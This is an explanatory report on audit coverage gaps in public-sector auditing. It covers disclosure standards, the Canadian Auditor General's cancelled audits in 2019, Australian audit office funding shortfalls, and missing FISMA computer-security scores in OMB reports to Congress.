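# Audit coverage gaps: what under-resourced auditors leave out, how legislatures are told, and what this means for audits of frontier AI developers

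## What is an audit coverage gap, and what should an auditor say about it?

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015) on federal computer security has a table of scores for 24 large agencies. The table lists "N/A" instead of a 2014 score for two of them, the Departments of Defense and Commerce.

A coverage gap is a part of an auditor's remit that the auditor did not examine, or did not examine fully, during the reporting period. Gaps are common because few public auditors have the staff to examine their whole remit every year. They become a problem when readers don't know about them. If an audit report has no finding against a body, readers cannot tell from that alone whether the auditor found nothing wrong or did not examine it.

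### Who audits whom, and for whom

A legislature votes money to ministries and agencies and relies on an auditor to check how they spent it. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the basic standard of the international organisation of national audit offices, names three parties to a public audit: the auditor, the responsible party (the people or bodies that answer for the accounts or programme being audited) and the intended users, who may be legislators, other overseers or the general public. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits on behalf of Congress. Large federal agencies also have an inspector general, an internal but independent watchdog who reports to both the agency head and Congress.

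A financial audit checks whether a body's accounts are free of material error, meaning error large enough to matter to someone relying on them. The law usually requires one every year. A performance audit examines whether a public programme is well run, and the auditor usually decides whether to do one. INTOSAI also recognises compliance audits, which test whether a body followed the laws and rules that apply to it.

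A missing financial audit is easier to spot than a missing performance audit, the other main type. In a financial audit, the audited body draws up its accounts and the auditor tests them, so a missing audit leaves a set of accounts with no auditor's report attached. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and the criteria and also does the measuring. If no auditor chooses a particular subject, no document shows that an audit is missing.

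### The audit universe and how to measure coverage

The audit universe is the full list of bodies, systems or activities that an auditor is responsible for and could examine. Coverage is the share of that universe that the auditor examined. This figure depends heavily on how one counts.

SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union, has an indicator called *Coverage of mandate by external audit* that counts audits. A national audit office earns three points for carrying out and reporting on all mandatory audits, two for at least 75%, and one for at least half. PEFA, a programme for rating how governments manage public money, instead weights central government bodies by their spending and revenue. If a government has 20 bodies, one of which handles 60% of the money, and the auditor examines every body except that one, coverage is 95% by number and 40% by value.

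IDI's *SAI PMF* (2025), a framework for rating national audit offices, counts sets of accounts but caps the score for financial audit coverage at 1 out of 4 if an office leaves out the government's central accounts or, where none exist, any of the three largest ministries. The same office could therefore get 2 points out of 3 from SIGMA and 1 out of 4 from IDI.

IDI's percentage has its own limitation, because it leaves out accounts that the office never received. If 100 bodies owe accounts and 60 submit them, an office that audits all 60 has covered 100% of the accounts it received but only 60% of those owed. IDI therefore reserves its two highest scores for offices that also report publicly on accounts that were never submitted. For performance audits, IDI sets no percentage, since the possible subjects are unlimited, and instead rates how well the office chooses its topics.

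### Four kinds of gap

The widest gap is the body that the auditor never selected. If an office checks a third of its agencies each year for compliance with the rules, the other two thirds are omitted entities, which belong to the universe but have no result in that year's report. IDI accepts this rotation because many offices cannot audit every body annually, provided that each body is audited within a reasonable period. In a single year's report, a body that is never audited may look exactly the same as one that is waiting its turn.

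Other audits have begun but are still unfinished on the reporting date. IDI expects an office to audit accounts within the legal deadline, or within six months of receiving them where the law sets none. It describes offices that must by law check every public account every year and have built up backlogs because they lack the staff. These are mostly in countries where the national auditor is also a court. A reader of the annual report learns nothing about the accounts still in the queue, although results may arrive a year or two later.

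An auditor may also finish on time by narrowing the work. According to the 2015 report, for example, the Commerce Department's inspector general looked mainly at policies and procedures and covered too few computer systems to support a score.

Finally, an auditor can go through the whole audit process without reaching an opinion. If a fire has destroyed a body's ledgers, the auditor may have to issue a disclaimed opinion, a formal statement that there was too little evidence to support any opinion on the accounts. Audits that are left open, narrowed or finished without a conclusion are all incomplete evaluations. Unlike an omitted entity, each leaves at least a file in the auditor's office.

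### Why the cause matters

The same kind of gap can have different causes. An audit may stay open because the auditor ran short of money or staff, the audited body refused access or submitted its accounts late, or the records no longer exist. Auditors use the term "scope limitation" for a restriction that keeps them from the evidence they need, whatever its cause.

Some audit offices plainly have too few people. Deschutes County, Oregon, had two internal auditors, who told the county's audit committee that they had not been independently reviewing finished audits because both of them worked on every audit (Deschutes County, 2024).

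A report should name the cause of a coverage gap, partly because each cause calls for a different remedy from a different person. The legislature can give an auditor a larger budget, but that will not give the auditor access to files a ministry refuses to show. When accounts are late, which is largely outside the auditor's control, IDI asks the audit office at least to tell those responsible and the public that the accounts did not arrive.

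The other reason is that the cause changes what a reader may infer about the part nobody examined. Suppose eight of ten agencies average 80 out of 100 on a test and the other two have no score. If those two refused access, the reader has reason to suspect that they would have scored lower than the rest, and that 80 overstates the average for all ten. If the auditor skipped them because they were low risk, they may well be better than average. If the auditor lost staff and dropped the last two audits on the calendar, the reader can infer almost nothing about how those agencies would have scored. A reader who sees only "N/A" can't tell which of these cases applies.

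Auditors have some reason to be vague about one of the four causes, a lack of staff. An auditor who reports it is admitting bad planning or asking for money, which can be awkward in a report addressed to the people who set the budget.

### The four audit opinions

The profession has a small set of fixed labels for what auditors should disclose in financial audits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* governs every opinion other than a clean one. INTOSAI has incorporated the board's standards into its own, so they apply to public auditors as well as private firms. National regulators continue to update their editions. IAASA, for example, revised its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* in May 2026.

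Under companion standard 700, an auditor with enough evidence that the accounts are free of material error gives an unmodified, or clean, opinion. Otherwise the auditor decides whether the problem is an error in the accounts or a lack of evidence, and whether its effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive when they extend beyond particular items, involve items that make up a substantial part of the accounts, or concern disclosures essential to understanding the accounts.

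| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence, which shows an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to know | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who issues a qualified opinion because of an error writes that the accounts are sound "except for the effects" of the matter. If the reason is missing evidence, the auditor writes "except for the possible effects" instead. Readers can therefore find coverage gaps among qualified opinions by looking for the word "possible". The IAASB rules out softer wording such as "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough.

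A disclaimer changes more of the report. The auditor must state that no opinion is given and that the evidence was insufficient, and must replace the usual statement that the accounts "have been audited" with one that the auditor "was engaged to audit" them. The report may not give a clean opinion on one item of the same accounts. It also normally omits the section on key audit matters, where auditors discuss the points that took most of their attention, because IAASB judged that this discussion would make the accounts seem more credible than was justified. One missing item can be enough for a disclaimer if it is large enough. In extremely rare cases, an auditor has good evidence on each of several uncertainties but still disclaims because their combined effect is impossible to judge.

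IAASB also requires the auditor to give the reasons whenever evidence is lacking, and it treats restrictions imposed by management more severely than circumstances outside management's control. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction, report a refusal to those who oversee the audited body, and try to get the evidence another way. If this fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Public auditors often have no right to resign, so a disclaimer may be their only option. A refusal may also change the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

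IAASB lists three sources of a scope limitation: circumstances outside the audited body's control, the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and restrictions by management. An audit office with too few people fits best under the second, but the examples there concern matters such as an auditor appointed too late to watch a stock count. IAASB gives no example of an auditor who lacks resources, though such an auditor still has a duty to modify the opinion and explain why.

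### What the Yellow Book requires

Performance audits have no set of labels like this, so auditors have to describe limitations in ordinary prose. The main American rules are GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book. The law requires federal inspectors general to follow it, and the current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

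GAO's *Report Content*, part of the Yellow Book's chapter on reporting performance audits, tells auditors to describe the scope and limitations of their work so that users can interpret the findings "without being misled". Auditors should report significant constraints, including refusals of access to records or people and excessive delays in granting it. If readers could mistake an audit's narrow aim for a broad one, the auditors should state which issues lay outside it. They should also explain how the items they tested relate to the whole population and whether the results apply to the rest of it.

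GAO also says auditors should put a warning beside an important finding, as well as in the methods section, which fewer people will read, when weak evidence bears on the finding and leaving out the warning would mislead readers. It says a complete report clearly states "what was and was not done".

Auditors normally declare that they followed the Yellow Book. If a scope limitation kept them from meeting one of its requirements, they must qualify that declaration and disclose which requirement they missed, why, and how missing it affected or could have affected the audit and the assurance it gives. This rule comes closest to a general duty to name the cause of a gap, but GAO's examples are restrictions on access to records and people, and again do not include a shortage of audit staff.

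### Audits that never began

All these duties apply to audit reports, so they don't cover audits that were never started. INTOSAI leaves national audit offices free to decide which audits to conduct and in what order, within their legal mandates. Under the full Yellow Book text that Deschutes County circulated to its audit committee, an audit organisation should take on work only if it has the time and resources to do it. GAO suggests that offices with limited resources rank their work accordingly. This is sensible advice for protecting quality, but an understaffed office that follows it will start fewer audits. GAO does not pair this advice with a requirement to publish a list of the audits the office passed over.

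Audits that stop midway get only slightly more attention. If auditors end one early and issue no report, they should record internally what they had done and why they stopped. They use professional judgement to decide whether to tell anyone else, including the body that asked for the audit. GAO's *General, Field Work, and Reporting Standards for Attestation Engagements*, a chapter of the 2007 edition, already had this rule in much the same words.

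As a result, these standards require less disclosure when the gap is larger. An inspector general who examines five computer systems out of fifty has to disclose the limit, but one who cancels the examination before it starts doesn't have to disclose anything.

Not listing what went unexamined is defensible for performance audits, because the list would be endless. The defence is much weaker for financial audits and for yearly evaluations that the law requires of named agencies. Their possible subjects form a finite list, and it would take an auditor very little effort to mark the ones left out.

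Two related sets of rules do cover audits that never began. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, cites a standard under which the head of internal audit must tell the board how limited resources affect coverage. The Port of Los Angeles' *Internal Audit Plan FY 2026* reproduces more of the standard, including a duty to explain why work was left out of the plan. Those explanations go to the organisation's own board and senior managers, and the standard does not require anyone to pass them on to a legislature. IDI looks for an audit plan that explains any difference between what an office is mandated to audit and what it intends to audit. But this is one of five criteria, and an office can ignore it and still score 3 out of 4 for the content of its plan. Whether a legislature hears about a public audit that never began therefore depends on the statutes it has passed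 and on what the auditor volunteers.

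## What do auditors drop when money or staff run short?

Canada's national auditor dropped five planned audits for lack of money. Sylvain Ricard, the interim Auditor General, named them in May 2019 when a House of Commons committee was reviewing his office's budget and Pat Kelly, a Conservative member, asked what the office had decided not to examine. The transcript, the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2019), also contains the office's first explanation of how it chose those five.

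### Why the cut falls on performance audits

The following February, Ricard described to the newly elected Standing Committee on Public Accounts how the office allocates staff time (*Evidence*, 2020). The office converts its budget into staff hours and assigns them first to the work that the law requires, which includes yearly financial audits of 80 to 90 federal and territorial bodies and an examination of each state-owned company at least once every ten years. It uses the remaining hours for performance audits.

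A small shortfall can therefore cause a large drop in performance audits. Suppose an office has 100 auditors and needs 60 of them for mandatory work. If it loses 10 auditors, it still needs the 60, so the number free for performance audits falls from 40 to 30, a cut of 25%. If the legislature then adds a mandatory audit that takes five people, only 25 remain, a total cut of 37.5%. In 2019, Canada's audit office did not receive C$10.8 million it had requested, about 12% of its budget. It expected to cut its performance audits from about 25 a year to 14, a fall of 44%.

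The office's budget had risen slightly, but its duties had grown faster. Andrew Hayes, the deputy auditor general, told MPs that the office received no extra money to audit the Trans Mountain Corporation, a state-owned pipeline company. It also received none when Parliament raised the number of bodies covered by its sustainable development work from 26 to 96. Mandatory work can also grow without a new law. Government programme spending rose by almost $75 billion in five years, and Ricard told the Standing Committee on Public Accounts in June 2019 that this gave his financial auditors more to check.

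Besides cancelling audits, the office cut back on things outsiders are less likely to notice. It put off replacing old computer systems, one of which still ran on DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. In June 2019 it was planning a narrower update instead of full follow-up audits, which check whether departments have fixed earlier problems. It also spent less time studying government programmes before auditing them, which is risky because the office uses this research to decide which audits matter most.

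An audit required by law can still be dropped if the law changes. In 2011 the Conservative government pressed the office to join a round of budget cuts. John Wiersema, then interim Auditor General, offered to save $6.7 million a year, mainly by doing fewer financial audits, according to a letter that an MP read to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts in June 2019. He proposed to stop 18 of them. About $1.4 million of the saving depended on Parliament or ministers changing the rules. Without such changes in 2019, Ricard had little to cut except performance audits.

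### How Canada's auditor chose the five

The cancelled audits were on combatting cybercrime, protecting Canada's north, heritage services, staff training, and the government's shared travel-booking system. All were at a very early stage. Ricard was almost certain that each would have cost about as much as a normal performance audit, so the office does not seem to have chosen them because of their cost.

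Ronald Bergin, who ran the office's strategic planning, said that an internal committee had reviewed the schedule and picked the five "least important" audits. MPs disliked this answer, and Ricard backed away from it. He said that all five needed doing and that the office ranks subjects by residual risk, the risk left after a department's own safeguards. The committee's chair, Kevin Sorenson, asked whether the office had dropped cybercrime and the north because the departments' internal audits were strong. Ricard did not confirm this. He gave no ranking of the five and said that it was "not an exact science".

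A month later, Casey Thomas, the office's assistant auditor general for performance audits, gave a more specific reason for dropping the cyber audit. Thomas said only one team had the expertise to do it. That team had planned one audit of Phoenix, the government's troubled payroll system, but found enough problems to justify a second, which left it no time to prepare for the next subject. Nick Whalen, a Liberal MP, concluded that extra money would not have produced a cyber audit that year. Ricard replied that the office had only one such team because it could not afford two.

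Both men may have been right, since money can pay for a second team, but that team would not be ready by next month. Either way, the cancellation is poor evidence that cybercrime was a low risk, because auditors can drop a subject when the staff with the skills to audit it are busy. This is most likely to happen with specialised subjects.

Whalen also suggested that perhaps MPs, who cared a great deal about cyber security and the Arctic, should set the priorities themselves. David Christopherson of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) objected that the law leaves that choice to the auditor, and that MPs would make it on political grounds.

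### What the parties said, and the government's case

Ricard's predecessor, Michael Ferguson, had asked in 2017 for a permanent increase of $21.5 million a year, which he said would only maintain the number of audits. The office received $8.3 million in the 2018 budget, of which $7 million was available for its operations. Ferguson then asked for a further $10.8 million but received none of it in the 2019 budget.

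At the May hearing, Kelly said that accountability was lost with each cancelled audit. His Conservative colleague Scot Davidson named cybercrime as a current concern. Christopherson was angrier, and said of cutting an auditor's money, "That's what autocrats do when they want to deny accountability." The governing Liberals were more sceptical at first. Alexandra Mendès pointed out that the office had received an increase, not a cut, and René Arseneault asked why $10 million would pay for only 15 more employees. By 13 June, the committee, including its Liberal members, had unanimously recommended that the office get its $10.8 million. The committee also wanted Parliament, not the government, to decide the budgets of officers such as the Auditor General.

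Christopherson speculated that ministers wanted to avoid an embarrassing cyber audit, or that officials were taking revenge for earlier findings. He thought it most likely that someone had made a mistake and the government was too proud to correct it. He offered no evidence for any of these explanations. Mendès suggested instead that the government lacked the money.

Nicholas Leswick of the Department of Finance, presenting the government's case, said that Ferguson had asked for a 31% increase in operating funds, enough for about 150 new employees, and that the department had to weigh this request against many others. He said Ferguson's office had received a 10% increase in 2018 and needed time to use the money. By his figures, the office's resources had grown 16% since 2015–16, faster than government spending as a whole. He could not disclose what the department had advised the minister.

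Leswick's figures and the auditors' complaint are compatible because they start from different years. Leswick measured growth from a low point after the 2011 cuts. Hayes started in 2011, when the office's budget equalled 0.03% of government programme spending, and said that without more money the share would fall to 0.023% by 2020–21. Ferguson had asked for enough to reach 0.027%. Hayes's measure seems more relevant to coverage because it compares the office's budget with the spending it audits, although the two need not grow in exact proportion, since auditing a $20 billion programme need not take twice as long as auditing a $10 billion one.

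Ricard also objected to the funding process, because his office had to ask the Department of Finance and the Treasury Board Secretariat for money while it was auditing both of them.

### When the money came, and when the subjects returned

The committee's letter produced no immediate result. The office asked for the same $10.8 million again in January 2020 and attached the letter. In May the government was still defending its earlier increase, saying it had added the equivalent of 38 full-time staff, according to openparliament.ca (2020), a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

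Meanwhile, the House of Commons asked for audits of the government's infrastructure plan and its response to COVID-19. Hogan (2020), in *2018–19 Departmental Results Report and 2020–21 Departmental Plan*, told the committee that the office had to defer other planned audits to do this work. Karen Hogan had become Auditor General that June, and in July she raised the request to $25 million a year. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, she explained that Ferguson's figures dated from 2017, that neglected computer systems cost more to modernise the longer they are left, and that she wanted to return performance audits to their earlier level.

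Hogan got the full amount. In *2019–20 Departmental Results Report and 2021–22 Departmental Plan* (Hogan, 2021), she called the committee's support "instrumental". She was thanking the people who review her budget, so the word may be partly courtesy, but the committee had publicly backed the request for almost two years.

The number of performance audits by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada kept falling until its funding increased. There were 13 in the year of the increase, according to the office's *2020–21 Departmental Results Report*.

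| Financial year | Performance audits | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 32 | |
| 2010–11 | 26 | Earlier funding pressure, and MPs had trouble keeping up with reports |
| 2018–19 | 21 | 552 staff |
| 2019–20 | 16 | 567 staff |
| 2020–21 | 13 | Audits requested by the Commons displaced others |
| 2024–25 | 20 | 752 staff; 25 audits planned |

In 2024–25 the office had 36% more staff than in 2018–19 but presented 20 performance audits, one fewer than in 2018–19 and five fewer than planned. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2025) attributes most of the shortfall against the plan to the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and prevented the auditors from presenting reports. But even 25 audits would have been only 19% more than in 2018–19. Some of the new money went to computer systems and training that the office had put off, and the number of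 audits doesn't measure how large each one was.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada audited two of the dropped subjects several years later. Its *2022 Reports 5 to 8 of the Auditor General of Canada* (2022), published in November 2022, included an audit of how well the government monitors its Arctic waters, the closest match to the dropped audit on protecting the north. Hogan found that the government had not addressed long-standing problems. The cybercrime audit appeared in June 2024, five years after the hearings, in the Office's *2024 Reports 5 to 7 of the Auditor General of Canada* (2024). It concluded that the government lacked the capacity and tools to fight cybercrime effectively.

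MPs in 2019 often called the dropped audit "cybersecurity", but a separate report covered the security of the government's own networks, and it came even later, on 21 October 2025. Hayes (2026), in *Opening statement before the Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, said that government rules required only 42% of federal organisations to use the central cyber defence services. The agencies in charge had no full inventory of government devices, and they coordinated too slowly during attacks. Nobody can know whether an audit in 2020 would have found the same faults or led anyone to fix them, but the delay left Parliament without an independent assessment of those networks for years.

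Output seems to have improved since then. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada planned at least 25 performance audits for 2025–26, and Hogan presented nine reports on one day in October 2026 (Duggan, 2026, *Financial intelligence watchdog plagued by delays, auditor general finds*). The office's plan for 2026–27 promises about 100 financial audits and six examinations of state-owned companies, but gives no number for performance audits, promising only "a range of" reports (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026). This makes a future shortfall harder to spot in performance audits, the work the office is most likely to cut.

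### Australia: a target and a shrinking reserve

Australia's parliament expects at least 48 performance audits a year from the Australian National Audit Office. The office completed 42 in 2019–20, and after the October 2020 budget, then Auditor-General Grant Hehir forecast 40 for the following year and 36 by 2024–25, as The Canberra Times reported. The office's funding had fallen by 23.7 million Australian dollars since 2016–17. Hehir warned a parliamentary committee that if the cuts continued, some agencies could go up to 20 years between audits. He also expected the remaining audits to be narrower and shallower.

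Hehir's example of what might be lost was the audit of the Leppington Triangle, a piece of land beside the future Western Sydney Airport. A mandatory financial audit found that the infrastructure department had paid $30 million for land worth $3 million. Hehir then started a performance audit, which led to two internal inquiries and a police investigation. That follow-up needed spare staff, and an office that commits all its staff time in advance can't investigate such a finding quickly.

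The Nightly's *Government watchdog cuts scrutiny amid dire funding shortage* reports that Anthony Albanese, then leader of the Labor opposition, called the 2020 cuts "payback" for the auditor's exposure of scandals, after the number of audits had fallen to 38 in a year. That figure is lower than the 42 reported for 2019–20, so the two outlets may have counted different periods. Albanese has been Prime Minister since 2022, and the shortage has continued under his government. This does not disprove his accusation, but it suggests that an auditor can be underfunded without a government wanting to punish it. The Nightly asked his office about the budget warning and printed no reply.

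The office did 44 audits in 2024–25, more than Hehir had forecast, but it lost 5.3 million dollars that year. It had run similar losses for five years and covered them from its reserves. Caralee McLiesh, the current Auditor-General, said this could not continue because the office needed the reserves to pay what it owes its employees. She expected the number of audits to fall to between 38 and 42 a year. The office must now also audit climate disclosures.

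The members of parliament who oversee the office have sided with her. Browne (2025), a think-tank director, noted that Linda Burney, the Labor chair of the public accounts committee, called the shortfall a "serious concern". In a May 2026 statement on the committee's behalf, *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee*, Burns (2026) said the office's long-term finances were still uncertain and gave a projected loss of $4 million for 2025–26. The committee was then considering the office's proposal for a more sustainable funding model.

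### The United States: dismissals and disputed funds

The recent American dispute is over who runs the audit offices as well as how much money they get. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and the White House cited changing priorities. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice with specific reasons, but the administration argued that the Constitution allows a president to remove these officials anyway. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and accused inspectors general of corruption and partisanship.

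Dismissing the head of an audit office affects its work differently from cutting its budget by a tenth. Career staff can finish the audits under way, so the number of reports may hold steady for some time. The choice of new subjects is more vulnerable, because an acting head whom the president can easily replace has a reason to avoid awkward ones. The dismissals alone don't show that acting heads avoided such subjects, or how many audits were not done, and acting heads could have avoided them even if the number of reports held steady.

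### Fewer audits or thinner ones

An audit office with too few staff hours can either examine fewer bodies properly or spread its staff over more of them. Canada's office mostly chose to examine fewer. Ricard said that it could not do audit work without meeting quality standards, so it had to do fewer audits. But Martin Dompierre, who ran performance audits by 2020, said that teams sometimes narrowed an audit when they lacked the capacity for its full scope. Hehir expected Australia to get fewer audits and less thorough ones.

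Whether an office finds more problems by auditing some programmes fully or all of them in less depth depends on how many more flaws auditors miss when they spend half as long on each audit. Suppose 4 of 40 programmes have a serious flaw, and the office can either fully audit 20 picked at random or spend half as long on each of the 40. If a full audit of a flawed programme finds the flaw 90% of the time, the office will find 1.8 of the four flaws on average. The shorter audits will find more only if each has more than a 45% chance of detecting a flaw that is there. Real offices don't pick at random, and the better they are at identifying risky programmes, the stronger the case for fewer, fuller audits.

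Thinner audits and fewer audits also mislead readers in different ways. In this example, a programme that nobody audited has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the audit was full, but only to about 5% if it was a thin audit that catches half of all flaws. Readers who mistake the thin audit for a full one will underestimate the risk almost fivefold. They can correct for this only if the auditor describes the narrower scope clearly, as in the limited review of the Commerce Department's computer security. With fewer audits, each report may be sound, but readers need a list of the programmes that were not audited.

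Targets such as Australia's 48 audits a year make it easy to see when an office does too few audits, but they could encourage it to do smaller ones. An office that reached 48 this way would show no shortfall in its annual total.

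## What was Congress told about agencies whose computer security was not fully evaluated?

US law requires an independent evaluation of every federal agency's computer security each year. Inspectors general can't drop these evaluations the way Canada's auditor dropped five performance audits, but they can narrow them or leave them without a conclusion.

Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), updated in 2014 by an act with the same initials, each agency's inspector general evaluates the agency's computer security. The White House budget office summarises the results in a yearly report to Congress. The reports for fiscal 2013, 2014 and 2015 (the US fiscal year ends on 30 September) cover 24 large agencies and a changing number of small ones.

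### How the scores worked

For fiscal 2014, inspectors general each examined 11 areas of their agency's computer security, such as staff training, remote access and the response to break-ins. They reported whether the agency had a programme in each area and which of 104 attributes those programmes had. OMB weighted the areas equally and converted the answers into a percentage.

This percentage reflects how many of the expected parts of a security programme exist, not how well they work. To judge quality, OMB relies on figures that agencies report about themselves, which can be much higher. The Department of Agriculture reported 100% for continuous monitoring of its networks in fiscal 2014, while its inspector general's answers gave it 53% overall. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to use an agency's own figures in place of a missing evaluation.

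### Commerce: a narrowed review, then no score

| Fiscal year | Commerce | Defense | Published average, large agencies | Average of the other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61 | N/A | 76 | 76.6 |
| 2013 | 87 (narrowed review) | N/A | 76 | 75.6 |
| 2014 | N/A | N/A | 76 | 76.1 |
| 2015 | 55 (new scoring method) | N/A | 68 | 68.7 |

The Commerce Department's score rose by 26 points in fiscal 2013, but it was based on a smaller review. OMB explained in a footnote that the inspector general had first assessed the risks and then reviewed a limited number of attributes, and that the score was calculated with a modified method. OMB did not say in the footnote how many attributes were reviewed or which ones.

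OMB gave three reasons for the missing 2014 score: several key security staff had left the inspector general's office, the office had to finish work on critical weather satellite systems, and it had other priorities. This explanation was useful because Congress could see from it that the gap arose in the auditor's office and not in the department. It also suggests that the inspector general was still examining some of the department's most important systems, though without producing a score.

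Congress could easily have missed all this. In the introduction to the same report, OMB praised Commerce for raising the share of its users who must log in with a smart card from 30% to 88%. OMB did not disclose until about 20 pages later that the department had no score from its inspector general.

OMB printed the 87 again in its fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2015 reports, without the footnote about the narrowed review. Anyone who read only those later reports would have seen a department that improved greatly, had no score for a year and then fell to 55.

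A new scoring method explains part of that fall. In fiscal 2015, inspectors general began to rate continuous monitoring on a five-step maturity scale, and most large agencies landed on the lowest step. The other 22 agencies lost 7.4 points on average between 2014 and 2015. Adding those points back to Commerce's 55 gives about 62 on the old scale, almost exactly its 2012 score. So the narrowed review probably contributed a lot to the score of 87. This adjustment is rough because scores changed very differently across agencies. The Interior Department fell by 35 points that year, while Health and Human Services rose by 23.

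The narrowed review also affected the government-wide average. OMB reported 76% for both 2012 and 2013 and described this as no significant change. The average for the other 22 agencies fell by about one point, but Commerce's score rose by 26 points, which was enough to offset the fall across all 23. The following year Commerce dropped out of the average, which stayed at 76% although the average for the other 22 had risen by half a point. These changes are small, but they show how a change in one agency's coverage can hide a change in the average for the rest.

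### Defense: no score in any year

The Department of Defense had no score in any of the reports, but the stated reason changed. For fiscal 2013, OMB wrote that the department's inspector general had asked for "N/A" because the department's specifications differed from the general FISMA requirements. For fiscal 2014 and 2015, OMB wrote that the department was too large for its inspector general to give a definite yes or no for every attribute.

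Both reasons may be true. A department with thousands of systems may have a sound procedure in one branch and none in another, so a single yes or no would be misleading. But if the requirements didn't fit, the budget office could have written separate ones for Defense. If the department was too big, the inspector general could have scored the army, navy and air force separately, or tested a sample of systems and reported the share that passed.

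Congress could also have had partial results. For fiscal 2014, OMB published the number of large agencies with a programme in each of the 11 areas. In eight of the areas the totals add up to 24, so the inspectors general for Defense and Commerce must have answered those questions, but readers could see their answers only as part of the totals. If an inspector general had fully scored eight of the 11 equally weighted areas, Congress could have known the agency's score to within 27 points, which is much more informative than "N/A".

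### How far could two missing scores move the average?

A reader can work out the effect of missing scores without guessing what they would have been. Suppose that scores run from L to U, that the bodies with scores make up a share c of the total, and that their average is m. The average for all the bodies must then lie between

c × m + (1 − c) × L and c × m + (1 − c) × U.

The lower figure is the result if every missing body gets the worst possible score, and the upper figure is the result if they all get the best. They differ by (1 − c) × (U − L), so on a 0–100 scale each percentage point of missing coverage adds one point of uncertainty.

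In fiscal 2014, 22 of the 24 large agencies had scores, which totaled 1,674 and averaged 76.1. OMB specified that its 76% average was "for reporting agencies", which excluded Commerce and Defense. The average for all 24 would have been 69.8 (1,674 ÷ 24) if those two had both scored 0, and 78.1 (1,874 ÷ 24) if both had scored 100.

The range extends further below the known average than above it because that average is already high. If Commerce's true score was between its earlier 87 and its later 55, the range for all 24 agencies narrows to between 72.0 and 77.5, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about Defense's score.

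Missing scores make comparisons between years even less certain. In fiscal 2013, only Defense's score was missing, but the average for all 24 agencies could still have been anywhere from 72.9 to 77.1, even if one accepts Commerce's score of 87. The true change from 2013 to 2014 could therefore have been anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of five. OMB reported that the average was the same in both years. The scores better support saying only that the average for the 22 agencies scored in both years rose from 75.6 to 76.1.

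### Two agencies, or two thirds of the accounts

Every agency has equal weight in these ranges, so leaving out the Department of Defense reduces coverage by only one twenty-fourth, the same as leaving out the National Science Foundation.

In the notes to the fiscal 2014 report, OMB gave Defense about 3.57 million of the 5.33 million ordinary user accounts, or 67%. The figures on smart-card logins imply nearly the same share. According to OMB, 41% of ordinary users in the civilian agencies had to log in with a card that year, compared with 88% at Defense and 73% across all 24 agencies. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of users, so if Defense's share of the users is w, then 88w + 41(1 − w) = 73, which makes w about 0.68.

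Defense also accounted for $8.96 billion of the $12.7 billion that the large agencies spent on computer security that year. On each measure, coverage in fiscal 2014 was:

| Measure | Share covered by the 22 scores |
|---|---|
| Number of agencies | 92% |
| Ordinary user accounts | at most 33% |
| Spending on computer security | 28% |

Accounts and spending are imperfect measures of what an attacker could damage, and much of Defense's spending went on research, training and similar work. Still, both suggest that Congress had inspector-general scores for about a third or less of the government's computing. Setting aside Commerce's small share, if the scored agencies also averaged 76 when weighted by accounts, the average for the whole government could be anywhere from 25 to 92, a range so wide that Congress could learn almost nothing from it about the government as a whole.

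OMB warned that the Department of Defense's size and strong performance had raised the government-wide smart-card figure, and it gave the civilian figure separately. But in the same report, it gave no similar warning about the government-wide average of the inspectors general's scores, which excluded Defense.

### Small agencies: scores that vanish

OMB listed 38 small agencies in its fiscal 2013 table. Three had no score because they had not given enough detail: the Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board, the Federal Election Commission and the Office of Special Counsel. The first two were still marked "N/A" in fiscal 2014 and 2015. A fourth body, Other Defense Civil Programs, had a score in 2013 but gave no answers in either of the next two years.

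OMB published an average score of 70% for 2013, but the 35 scores in the table average 76%. The average comes to 70% only if the three missing agencies count as zeros, a treatment OMB did not explain. Its count of agencies in each band confirms this, since it put ten agencies below 65% when only seven had scores that low.

A year later, OMB seems to have left the missing agencies out of the average instead. It reported 73%, close to the 74% average of the 38 scores in the table, whereas counting the four missing agencies as zeros would have given 67%. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that small agencies had improved by three points, but the 34 agencies with scores in both years averaged about 76% each time.

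Two scores also disappeared after publication. The National Endowment for the Arts had 92% and the National Archives had 18% in the fiscal 2013 report, but the next two reports list both as "N/A" for that year. One was among the best scores and the other was the worst, so this doesn't look like an attempt to flatter anyone, but neither later report explains the change. Two other agencies seem to have had their 2013 results swapped. The Overseas Private Investment Corporation had 74% in the first report and 84% in the later ones, while Other Defense Civil Programs went from 84% to 74%. Other Defense Civil Programs gave no further answers, so Congress doesn't even know its last score for certain.

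The fiscal 2015 report is inconsistent about how many agencies were missing. OMB wrote that seven small agencies had provided no data, but marked only three as "N/A" in the table. The table is probably right, because its 43 scores average 69%, the same as the published average. The figure of seven may come from an earlier draft, written before four more agencies had sent in their results. A note below the table also refers to a "Federal Election Board", which is not one of the agencies listed.

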